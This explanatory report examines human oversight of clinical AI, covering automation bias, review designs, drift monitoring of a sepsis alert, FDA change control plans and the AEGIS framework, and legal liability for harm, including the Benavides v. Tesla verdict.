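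A stronger test would give AI to a randomly chosen half of a group of doctors for a year and then compare how well both halves worked without it. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but not proof that AI erodes skill. If a hospital's doctors never have to work without AI, loss of skill matters mainly because it makes them less able to check the system.

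### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who supervise automated systems can take the blame when something goes wrong, even though they had limited control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts stressed the mistakes of the operators and pilots.

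For example, the reviewer in the arithmetic above catches 30 errors in 1,000 cases and misses 20. If one of the missed errors harms a patient, an investigator will see that she approved it and, looking only at that case, may think she should have noticed. The 30 errors she caught will injure no one, so no one will investigate them. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would correct MCAS on the 737 MAX, which made the crews the last safeguard against a fault they had not been told about.

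Elish's cases show that people can blame the nearest human unfairly, but not how often they do. Some users are at fault, such as a nurse who silences an alarm without looking at the patient. Mishra discusses two considerations from the philosophy of blame that help to separate fair blame from unfair blame. Ignorance is more blameworthy if the person could reasonably have foreseen its consequences, and less so if the missing information was hard to obtain. The nurse could easily have looked at her patient, but she could not have found out that the laboratory had changed its units.

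Holding users accountable may not make them check more carefully. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so a user's honest account of what she checked may be wrong.

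Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) write in *Calibrating AI Reliance* that physicians have to follow AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and that others may criticise them for failing to do either. Always getting this right would take a superhuman ability to judge when to trust the system, so Patil and colleagues want healthcare organisations to give physicians more support.

Doctors learn from feedback how far to trust colleagues and laboratory tests, but AI users often lack such feedback. Suppose a doctor uses a tool 20 times a week and it is wrong one time in 20. She meets about one error a week, but if she learns what happened to only a quarter of her patients, she will discover about one error a month. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the growing mismatch between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to rely on it. Every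 output that seems satisfactory can add to this mismatch, and serious failures may be too rare to correct it.

### Judging before seeing the output

Users can protect their judgement by recording it before seeing the AI's output. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to read the image before they open the AI's output (*What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*). He says that, of the available protections against anchoring on someone else's answer, this takes the least effort, but he offers no trial as evidence.

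Whether comparing a doctor's own reading with the model's answer reduces errors depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose each of 1,000 cases needs a yes or no, and the doctor alone is wrong in 100 and the model in 50. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in five cases and they disagree in 140. If the doctor always defers to the model, 50 errors remain, as many as if she had not read the cases. If a second doctor settles the disagreements and is right in 90% of them, only 19 errors remain. But if half of the model's errors fall on cases the doctor also gets wrong, 35 remain even with the second doctor, because nobody questions an answer on which the first doctor and the model agree.

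Breast screening already has a similar arrangement, in which a further reading settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past images from 50,000 British women to test replacing one of the two readers with AI. After people settled the 8,732 cases that needed a further reading, the results were no more than 5% worse than those of two human readers. The study was retrospective, so no patient's care depended on the decisions made in it.

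Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output takes time, and users may resent it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that made 199 people think before accepting AI advice about healthier meals, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. A hospital that asks for a first reading therefore has to make sure that staff don't just click through it. Researchers are running eye-tracking studies on whether radiologists should see AI output at once or only on request, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

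### Training on known failures

Article 14 assumes that awareness of automation bias is useful. A second experiment in Skitka's report tested this with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Students who learned about the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed as many of the events that the aid failed to announce as students with ordinary training did.

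Telling students they must verify every instruction had no clear effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the screen. Adding a co-pilot did not help either, although in this experiment the co-pilot was also doing multiplication problems. A hospital should therefore not assume that two distracted people are a better safeguard than one.

Telling users how a particular system fails seems more useful than giving them general warnings. If local validation shows that the sepsis alert often misses patients whose blood results arrive late, the hospital can tell nurses to examine those patients regardless of the alert. This also gives nurses something to do when the alert does not go off, which is when Skitka's training failed. It does not help with failures the hospital has not discovered.

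### Showing uncertainty

A system can also indicate which outputs deserve more suspicion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians judged six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a percentage and a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings behind the percentages and lights.

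The group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights. The lights may also work less well in practice, because the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might check it even less.

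The number on the screen also has to mean what users think it means. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 is not an 87% chance of cancer. A developer can claim that it is only after showing that about 87 of every 100 patients with that score have cancer, and the hospital has to confirm this for its own patients.

### Reserving review for selected cases

If people cannot check every case well, they could check only those in which the model is least confident. Suppose the model that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases also gives a confidence score for each case, and the 200 cases with the lowest scores contain 35 of the errors. A reviewer who checks only those 200, as accurately as before, corrects 21 errors and introduces about three. That leaves about 32 errors, compared with 39 if she reviewed all 1,000 cases, and she reviews only a fifth as many.

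These are also likely to be the hardest cases. If she wrongly overturned 6% of the correct outputs instead of 2%, the total would be 39 again. Nobody would review the 15 errors that the model made confidently, and some of those could be the most dangerous. The hospital could also send the reviewer a small random sample of confident outputs, which would prevent few errors but show how common errors are among those outputs.

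A hospital can find out whether any of these designs works by planting known errors among a reviewer's cases, as the skin clinic could with missed melanomas. The hospital would need to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it. If the reviewer caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would be about 46% to 72%. That would show she catches more than the 38% needed in the example above, provided she overturns only 2% of correct outputs, a rate the hospital also has to measure.

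## Monitoring performance and approving updates

A sepsis alert that passed every test last year may perform worse now, or the developer may have replaced the model. Somebody has to keep measuring the alert's performance for as long as nurses rely on it, and somebody has to decide whether each new version is good enough to replace the old one.

In England, the NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* tells hospitals to monitor continuously for drift. The developer must legally carry out post-market surveillance, which means collecting and reviewing evidence about a device after it is sold, and hospitals are responsible for helping. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) observes that current guidance does not specify how to measure safety and effectiveness over time, so hospitals and developers largely have to choose their own measures.

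### A monitoring plan

The monitoring plan starts with a log that records the time of every score, the model's version, the alarm threshold, the measurements used and when each one arrived. The log should also show whether an alarm sounded, who answered it and what they did. Without the version number, analysts could easily mix results from before and after an update. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, because a small hospital may need nearly two years of cases to detect a fall in accuracy.

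The hospital then sets limits for a review and for switching the alert off. The limits here are invented:

| What the hospital watches | Review if | Switch off if | Who gets the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood results that reach the alert within an hour, checked daily | Below 95% | Below 70% | IT manager on duty |
| Number of alarms, checked daily | Half or double the usual number | None for a whole day | IT manager on duty |
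| Alarms answered within 15 minutes, checked monthly | Below 80% | Below 50% | Head nurse |
| Confirmed septic patients flagged, checked monthly | Two or fewer of the last five | Fewer than 30 of the last 50 | Doctor responsible for the alert |

The last limit for switching off is much looser than the limit for a review because an alert that catches 70% of septic patients still helps most of them. Each person in the last column needs the power to act and a deputy for nights and holidays. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that used AI to predict patients' length of stay and appointed clinical owners who could stop it if it behaved abnormally.

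Large hospitals have to monitor many AI products. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds at least 12 a month. If each needed one day of monitoring a month, Inova would need three or four full-time staff now and more than ten a year from now. Its suppliers provided performance reports, but each covered a single feature, which made the results hard to compare. Inova now uses a commercial platform to monitor them all in one place. Mount Sinai in New York is testing the same platform, but says it cannot yet automate the whole process.

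### A change in inputs or a change in accuracy

The alert's input data can change without making the alert less accurate. In a review of drift in medical AI, Rotalinti and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why health data change, including more accurate measuring equipment and shifts in patients' age or diet.

A hospital can monitor inputs without knowing who had sepsis, so it can spot a change quickly. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of patients below each possible reading in two periods and finds the largest gap. If 30% of last year's patients had a temperature below 36.5°C and only 20% of this month's patients do, the largest gap is at least ten percentage points. With 100 patients in each period, the gap has to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 in each, two points are enough, so a large hospital will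 get warnings about changes too small to matter.

Accuracy can also fall while the inputs hardly change. Suppose a new infection causes sepsis without fever. Only 5% of inpatients develop sepsis, so even if all their temperatures changed, the gap across the whole hospital could not exceed about five percentage points. With 1,000 patients in each period, the test needs a gap of about six, so it would probably give no warning while the alert missed most of the new cases. Input checks can reveal a broken data feed within a day, but the hospital needs confirmed outcomes to know whether the alert still finds septic patients.

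The hospital should also compare every result with the one from its original local validation. If the alert's sensitivity falls by one point every quarter, a comparison with the previous quarter will never look alarming, even though the total loss reaches ten points in two and a half years.

### How long it takes to notice

Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at a small hospital that confirms five cases of sepsis a month. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false warning if nothing has changed. It looks only for a fall, so it uses a one-sided test. If *p*₀ is the old sensitivity and *p*₁ the new one, the number of septic patients it needs is about

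*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false warning and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The answer is 109 patients, which takes the hospital nearly two years. It would then start a review if the alert had flagged 80 or fewer of them. Larger falls are much easier to detect:

| Sensitivity falls from 80% to | Septic patients needed | One hospital, five a month | Ten hospitals, 50 a month |
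|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 6 months | Under 3 weeks |
| 70% | 109 | 22 months | About 2 months |
| 75% | 419 | 7 years | About 8 months |

Among 109 septic patients, the worse alert misses about 11 whom the old one would have caught. Ten hospitals working separately would miss about 110 such patients before each had enough cases to detect the difference, but only about 11 in total if they pooled their results.

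Pooling assumes that the hospitals use the same version in similar ways and that the fall in sensitivity affects all of them. If sensitivity falls to 70% at only one of the ten, the pooled figure falls from 80% to 79%. Detecting that would take about 10,000 cases, or nearly 17 years. Analysts should also examine each hospital separately, especially after a local change such as a new laboratory system.

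The monthly limit in the plan gives a quicker but less reliable warning. If the alert's sensitivity is still 80%, it will flag two or fewer of five septic patients about once every 17 months by chance. If its sensitivity has fallen to 70%, this will happen about once every six months. The hospital should not switch the alert off on such weak evidence, but staff can read the missed patients' records. If all three missed patients had blood results that never reached the alert, the hospital has probably found the fault without waiting for 109 cases.

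Some operators can judge performance sooner than others. A water company can compare each day's demand forecast with actual use, which gives it 30 checks a month. An airline has far too few bad landings to judge performance by counting them, so it would have to track warning signs, such as how often the landing aid's position estimate differs from satellite navigation.

### Why outcomes mislead

The calculation assumes that the hospital soon learns which patients had sepsis, but a laboratory may take days to identify an infection, and clinicians may take weeks to review the record. If confirmation takes two months, the hospital detects the fall after about 24 months instead of 22. The first cases it confirms are also likely to be the obvious ones, so the most recent figures may look too good.

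Staff also seldom check patients the alert did not flag, so some cases go undiagnosed, which can inflate the measured sensitivity and hide a drop in the true one. Suppose the hospital identifies every septic patient who was flagged but only four in ten of those the alert missed. If the true sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%, the measured one drops only from 91% to 85%. The hospital would need about 193 recorded cases, or almost four years of data, to detect this smaller drop.

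Checking a random sample of unflagged patients would remove the bias but find few cases. Among 200 such patients, a hospital would expect two or three with sepsis at the old sensitivity and three or four at the new one. It would do better to check mainly unflagged patients who later received antibiotics or moved to intensive care, and add a small random sample to look for cases this misses.

A useful alert can also prevent the event it predicted. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, warns that this can make a good system appear less accurate. Suppose 50 patients would develop sepsis without treatment and the alert flags 40 of them. If early antibiotics prevent sepsis in 20 of the 40, the hospital records 30 septic patients, 20 of whom were flagged. The alert's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% because the nurses responded well. Blood cultures prompted by the alert may instead make the system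 appear more accurate, as with Epic's revised model.

This feedback becomes dangerous if the developer retrains the model on such records. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern of test results, and 40 of them would develop sepsis if nobody acted. The model flags them all, and treatment reduces the number to 20. A model retrained on these records learns to assign the pattern a 20% risk. If the alert threshold is 25%, the new version stops flagging these patients, and the number who develop sepsis may return to 40. The developer therefore needs to know who was treated because of an alert, which is another reason to log what staff did. Even with those logs, the developer cannot tell which of the treated patients would have developed sepsis without treatment.

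### Changes authorised in advance

Most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval and do not learn from new data, as Farhad Abtahi of Sweden's Karolinska Institute explains in Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report. Each improvement requires retraining and validation. In the United States, a significant change can also require another FDA submission, which may discourage developers from correcting a model that has drifted.

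A predetermined change control plan reduces this problem. A developer includes the plan in its application to sell an AI device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the current policy. The agency issued a final version in December 2024 and the current one in August 2025.

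The plan has three parts. For a yearly retraining of the sepsis alert, they might contain:

| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the same model every year on recent records of adult inpatients, with the same inputs and purpose |
| Modification protocol | Use records from at least 20 hospitals and keep the test patients separate. Release the new version only if its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 90%. Give hospitals 30 days' notice and keep the old version available |
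| Impact assessment | Retraining may help the model cope with new laboratory equipment but make it worse for small groups, so test pregnant patients and other important groups separately |

The plan would permit this change if the new version met every condition. If the new version's sensitivity were 79%, the developer could not lower the limit to release that version under the plan.

An extension to children would be excluded because the FDA cleared the alert for adults, and children have different normal pulse rates and blood results. The developer would need a new submission with evidence from children. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission.

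The protocol's limits need as much scrutiny as the model does. If the plan required only that sensitivity not fall, the developer could comply by lowering the alarm threshold, which would cause more false alarms. The developer does not need a new FDA review for an update made under the plan, but a careful hospital will still test the update on its own records.

Developers may also test too many versions on the same patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system called Hyperscribe, whose developers run every changed version through a full benchmark before release. This is a good way to catch changes that break something else. But suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 400 septic patients, and every version has a true sensitivity of 80%. If their errors were unrelated, the best version would score nearly 84% on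 average by luck. The developer should reserve a fresh set of patients for testing the version it finally chooses.

The EU AI Act also lets developers describe some changes in advance so that those changes do not need a new assessment. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that Britain's National Commission recommended staged authorisation and wider use of change control plans.

### AEGIS

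A change control plan still needs rules that turn test results into decisions. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 October, proposes such rules. The framework, developed at the Karolinska Institute, separately assesses whether a new version is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe.

AEGIS tests each new version on a "golden" set of patients that never changes and that developers never use for training. It checks the version in use on the latest batch of patients, who then join the training data for the next version. A preprint from March 2026 gives the rules for a trial with a sepsis model, the main ones being:

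| Output | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reject | The new version's sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Its sensitivity is below 66%, its specificity is below 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the inputs have changed significantly, or there is a concern about fairness or explanations |
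| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm, issued separately | The version in use falls below 65%, does clearly worse on new patients than on the golden set, or faces changes in more than 90% of its inputs |

The first rule that applies determines the decision. The alarm can accompany any of the four decisions, because a good new version may be ready while the old one is failing. If AEGIS rejects the new version and raises the alarm, the hospital has no safe version to use and needs another way to watch for sepsis.

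Afdideh and colleagues used records of 20,336 intensive care patients from one hospital and set aside 4,067 as the golden set. They trained 11 versions, numbered 0 to 10. The later batches included patients from a second hospital and data the researchers had deliberately distorted.

| Version | New data | Sensitivity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the first hospital | 72–75% | Approve |
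| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 81% | Conditional approval |
| 7 | First hospital | 70% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme false readings | 70% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | First hospital | 82% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with false readings and many wrong diagnoses | 43% | Reject, with alarm |

Versions 6 and 7 illustrate that a change in inputs is different from a change in accuracy. About 41% of the inputs changed in version 6, yet sensitivity rose. In version 7, no inputs changed significantly but sensitivity fell, which the researchers attribute to the second hospital's data still being in the training set.

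The experiment shows that the rules can produce every type of decision, including a decision to stop a release, but it does not show that they would protect patients. Afdideh and colleagues say that neither the model nor the thresholds are ready for clinical use. The model also used measurements from each patient's whole stay, so it was not predicting sepsis in advance.

The preprint's results also show some weaknesses in the rules. Version 8 had a sensitivity of 69.7%, 2.6 points below the first version's 72.3%. Under the 1.5-point rule it should have gone to clinical review, but AEGIS approved it. A change in 80% of the inputs would trigger neither conditional approval nor the alarm, because it falls between their ranges. Version 9 passed even though its specificity was 85.6%, compared with 93.3% for the first version. Among 1,000 patients without sepsis, false alarms would rise from 67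 to 144, enough to overwhelm a ward staffed for the old number.

The golden set may also contain too few septic patients to measure sensitivity precisely. The researchers recommend confidence intervals for samples below about 500 patients, and considered the set's 4,067 patients enough to compare percentages without them. But sensitivity is calculated only from patients with sepsis, and the set would contain only about 360 of them if their share was the same as in the first training set. The 1.5-point limit would then correspond to five or six patients, so chance could easily decide whether a version goes to review.

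A second trial, with software that outlines brain tumours on scans, relied on a real difference between patients. AEGIS approved several versions trained on scans taken after treatment. The researchers then added scans taken before surgery. The first addition improved the software, but later ones made it worse on the golden set of post-treatment scans. It still did well on the new scans, so a developer that looked only at those would have thought it was improving. AEGIS rejected the last five versions.

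### What incident reports can reveal

Regulators also learn about problems from incident reports. The FDA's main database of these is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic assessment of how the agency monitors AI devices after sale. It examined 943 adverse events involving 823 devices from 2010 to 2023 and, as Afdideh and colleagues report, found the system "insufficient for properly assessing the safety and effectiveness" of these devices.

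That is little more than one report per device in 14 years. It could mean that the devices rarely cause harm, or that people seldom notice when they do. A report can describe a particular event, such as an alert that stopped working after an update, and a few similar reports may help an investigator find a shared fault. But drift does not count as an adverse event, so the database has no category for a gradual fall in sensitivity.

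A nurse in the UK can use the Yellow Card scheme to report that AI software failed to flag a patient who was becoming ill, but only if she connects the illness with the software. She may have no reason to, because without an alert she sees a patient becoming ill, which happens on every ward with or without AI.

Even good reporting would not give a failure rate. Suppose 300 hospitals use the alert and each has five septic patients a month. If the alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the number of patients it misses rises from 300 a month to 450. If staff report one missed patient in 100, the regulator receives three reports a month before the fall and four or five afterwards. It would see the same increase if the alert had not changed and the developer had sold it to 150 more hospitals. To tell these two cases apart, the regulator needs to know how many septic patients the alert assessed,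 which incident reports do not show.

Regulators may also struggle to identify the AI products in their own records. Newsbeast describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in the European Union's device database. The researchers found documented AI in 386 of the products, but could identify it from the database alone in only 28. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) also points to problems with the quality and availability of regulators' data.

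The developer can best see a pattern because it knows which version each hospital uses and can compare them. With 300 customers, it could collect data on 109 septic patients from little more than two days of admissions, but the hospitals would first need to send their counts of flagged and missed cases. Babic and colleagues recommended quarterly updates on drift and stability. If developers had to include those counts for each version and hospital, a regulator could see a fall in performance that no single hospital had enough patients to detect.

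## Who answers for harm when the system was wrong

A patient who sues over an AI system's mistake has to prove things she could not observe. The hospital has the logs, and the developer has the test results and other customers' complaints.

Suppose a woman has a mammogram at a hospital where one radiologist reads most images with help from AI. The software gives her image a low score, and the radiologist reports it as normal. Fourteen months later she has breast cancer that has spread, and another radiologist finds a faint shadow on the old image. The hospital had installed a new make of mammography machine two months before her scan. The developer advertises that its software flags 90% of cancers, but on images from this machine it flags only 70%.

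She cannot sue the software itself, which has no legal personality in England and Wales, as the law firm Browne Jacobson notes. She may have three other claims:

| Claim | What she has to prove | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the radiologist | A competent radiologist would have called her back, and earlier treatment would have left her better off | The hospital, which has the image and the record of how the radiologist read it |
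| Negligence by the hospital | The hospital took too little care in choosing, testing or monitoring the software, and proper care would have prevented the harm | The hospital, which has the contract, test results and monitoring reports |
| Defect in the software | The software was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this harmed her | The developer, which has the test data and reports from other hospitals |

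### The claim against the radiologist

In English law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, provided their view is logical. If a radiologist is accused of missing a cancer, an expert can examine the image, but an expert who knows where the cancer was will find the shadow more easily than the radiologist could. A fairer test would be to mix the image with 50 others and show them all to ten radiologists. If six of them pass it as normal, the negligence claim is weak.

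Whether a panel judges a radiologist careless may depend on whether its members see the AI's output. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers who saw the AI's output caught far fewer of the cancers the AI missed than those who didn't. A panel that reads without the AI might therefore call the radiologist careless for a mistake most of its members would have made with it.

The patient must also show that the delay harmed her. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut his chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. He lost in the House of Lords because he would probably not have survived even with prompt treatment. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance.

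### The claim against the hospital

A hospital normally has to pay for the negligence of the radiologists it employs. If the radiologist did nothing wrong, the patient needs a separate case against the hospital. She could argue that the hospital should have retested the software when it changed machines. An American patient could cite the survey by Chang and colleagues as evidence that testing is normal practice.

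The hospital might reply that monitoring would not have revealed the fault in time. It needs about 20 confirmed cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%. At five a month, it would have had only ten by the time of the patient's scan. Her better argument is that the hospital could have tested the software on stored images from the new machine before using it on patients. If nobody ran that test, she may find it easier to show carelessness but harder to show what the test would have found.

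### The claim against the developer

A patient needs evidence about many cases to prove that software is defective, because software that flags 90% of cancers misses one in ten even when it works as advertised. There is a precedent for using such evidence. According to Mondaq, the EU's highest court ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker could be defective because it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even without proof that the patient's own device was faulty.

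Even if 70% sensitivity is a defect, the software might also have missed her cancer at the advertised 90%. Of every 100 cancers, it misses 30 on the new machine and would miss ten if it performed as advertised. If those ten are among the 30, the defect causes 20 of the 30 misses, so it probably caused hers. If sensitivity had fallen only to 85%, the defect would cause five of 15 misses and probably would not have caused hers. A court might want more evidence than these averages, and she would still have to show that the radiologist would have acted if the software had flagged the cancer.

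### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's Product Liability Directive, makes this claim easier. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless.

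If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, which matters when the raw evidence is a very long set of logs. The developer can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

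In some situations the court presumes part of her case:

| What the court presumes | Condition | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence | It withholds its results for the new machine |
| Defect | The patient shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The software lacks clinical evidence that device law requires |
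| Defect | She shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | The software freezes and gives every image the same score |
| Causation | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | The software misses too many cancers, and doctors found hers late |
| Defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and she shows that the defect or causal link is likely | Nobody can explain why the network gave her image a low score |

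The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with the calculation about 85% sensitivity. The last presumption may add little where courts already decide civil cases on what is more likely than not. It should help more in countries such as Germany, where judges generally want to be nearly certain. The AI Act's high-risk duties will give patients more mandatory rules to rely on, but they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

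The developer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a developer that never checked the new machine has no defence if a check was possible. The developer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale from software under its control, including those caused by a missing safety update.

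If the radiologist was also at fault, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, though national law may let it recover part of the money from others. No contract can limit what the developer owes the patient. A hospital that uses the software as supplied is not liable under the directive, but it counts as a manufacturer if it builds its own software, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into service.

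The directive does not help her prove negligence by the hospital or the radiologist. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient may therefore find it easier to sue the developer even when the hospital made the worse mistake.

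### Pre-emption and contracts in the United States

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) specifically for AI products. Patients have to rely on general state law, and American courts have not settled whether software alone is a product.

Federal law can also block a claim under state law. Lawyers call this pre-emption. A 1976 statute stops states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the statute bars most claims about the safety of a device with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. A patient can still sue under state law for conduct that also broke a federal requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims about a device cleared through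 510(k), because that procedure mainly compares a new device with an older one. Most AI devices have come through 510(k), so their developers usually cannot rely on pre-emption.

Pre-emption protects the developers that have shown the FDA the most evidence, which seems reasonable, but approval reflects what the FDA knew at the time. If a fault later appears with a new machine, the patient may have no claim against the developer, even though nobody had assessed that risk.

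Contracts can move the cost from the developer to the hospital. Suppose a licence limits the developer's liability to one year's fee of $80,000. If a patient wins $2 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $80,000 from the developer. Under an indemnity clause, the hospital might also have to reimburse the developer for patients' claims against the developer. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to bargain over these terms.

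### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known division of fault between a user and a developer comes from a car crash. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone, and while looking for it he ran a stop sign at 65 miles an hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

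In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had settled separately. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

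The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for and done more to make sure drivers paid attention. Tesla blamed McGee, who had admitted he was distracted. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, he was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver-assistance features.

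The plaintiffs in this case also had trouble getting evidence. Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a record of what its cameras had detected, but the company said for years that it did not have the data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer in 2024, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. The judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she made the company pay for retrieving it.

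According to the data, the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. The plaintiffs used this to argue that the car should have warned McGee, and Tesla used it to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in about 1.8 seconds, so a warning at that point might not have given McGee, who was looking for his phone, enough time. The argument that Autopilot should not have been available on that road seems stronger.

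A federal appeals court may still overturn the verdict. The trial judge refused to set it aside in February 2026 (Horvitz & Levy, *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions*, 2026), and on 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking the appeals court to do so (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs say the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

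In most states, according to Marquette University Law School, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing if he sued for his own injuries. Under the European Union's new directive, McGee's fault would not have reduced what Tesla owed the two victims if they proved that a defect also caused the crash.

### How people assign blame

A jury cannot make an AI system pay damages, but jurors may still blame it. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues directly tested where that blame goes, using 199 Americans recruited online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four written cases, including one in which an AI system deleted a company's data. They divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told the participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

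Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks, 69 (36.3%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One of the divisions was 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Once the AI was out, these people could give its 15% to the company, raise everyone's share in proportion, or do something else:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
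| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| One participant's actual answer | 25% | 30% | 45% |

In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This figure counts any case where the company doesn't take the AI's whole share as a shift, but whether the company should take all of it is open to dispute. In 27% of the judgments, the blame on the victim or user rose more than proportionally, which is better evidence that people move blame away from the company.

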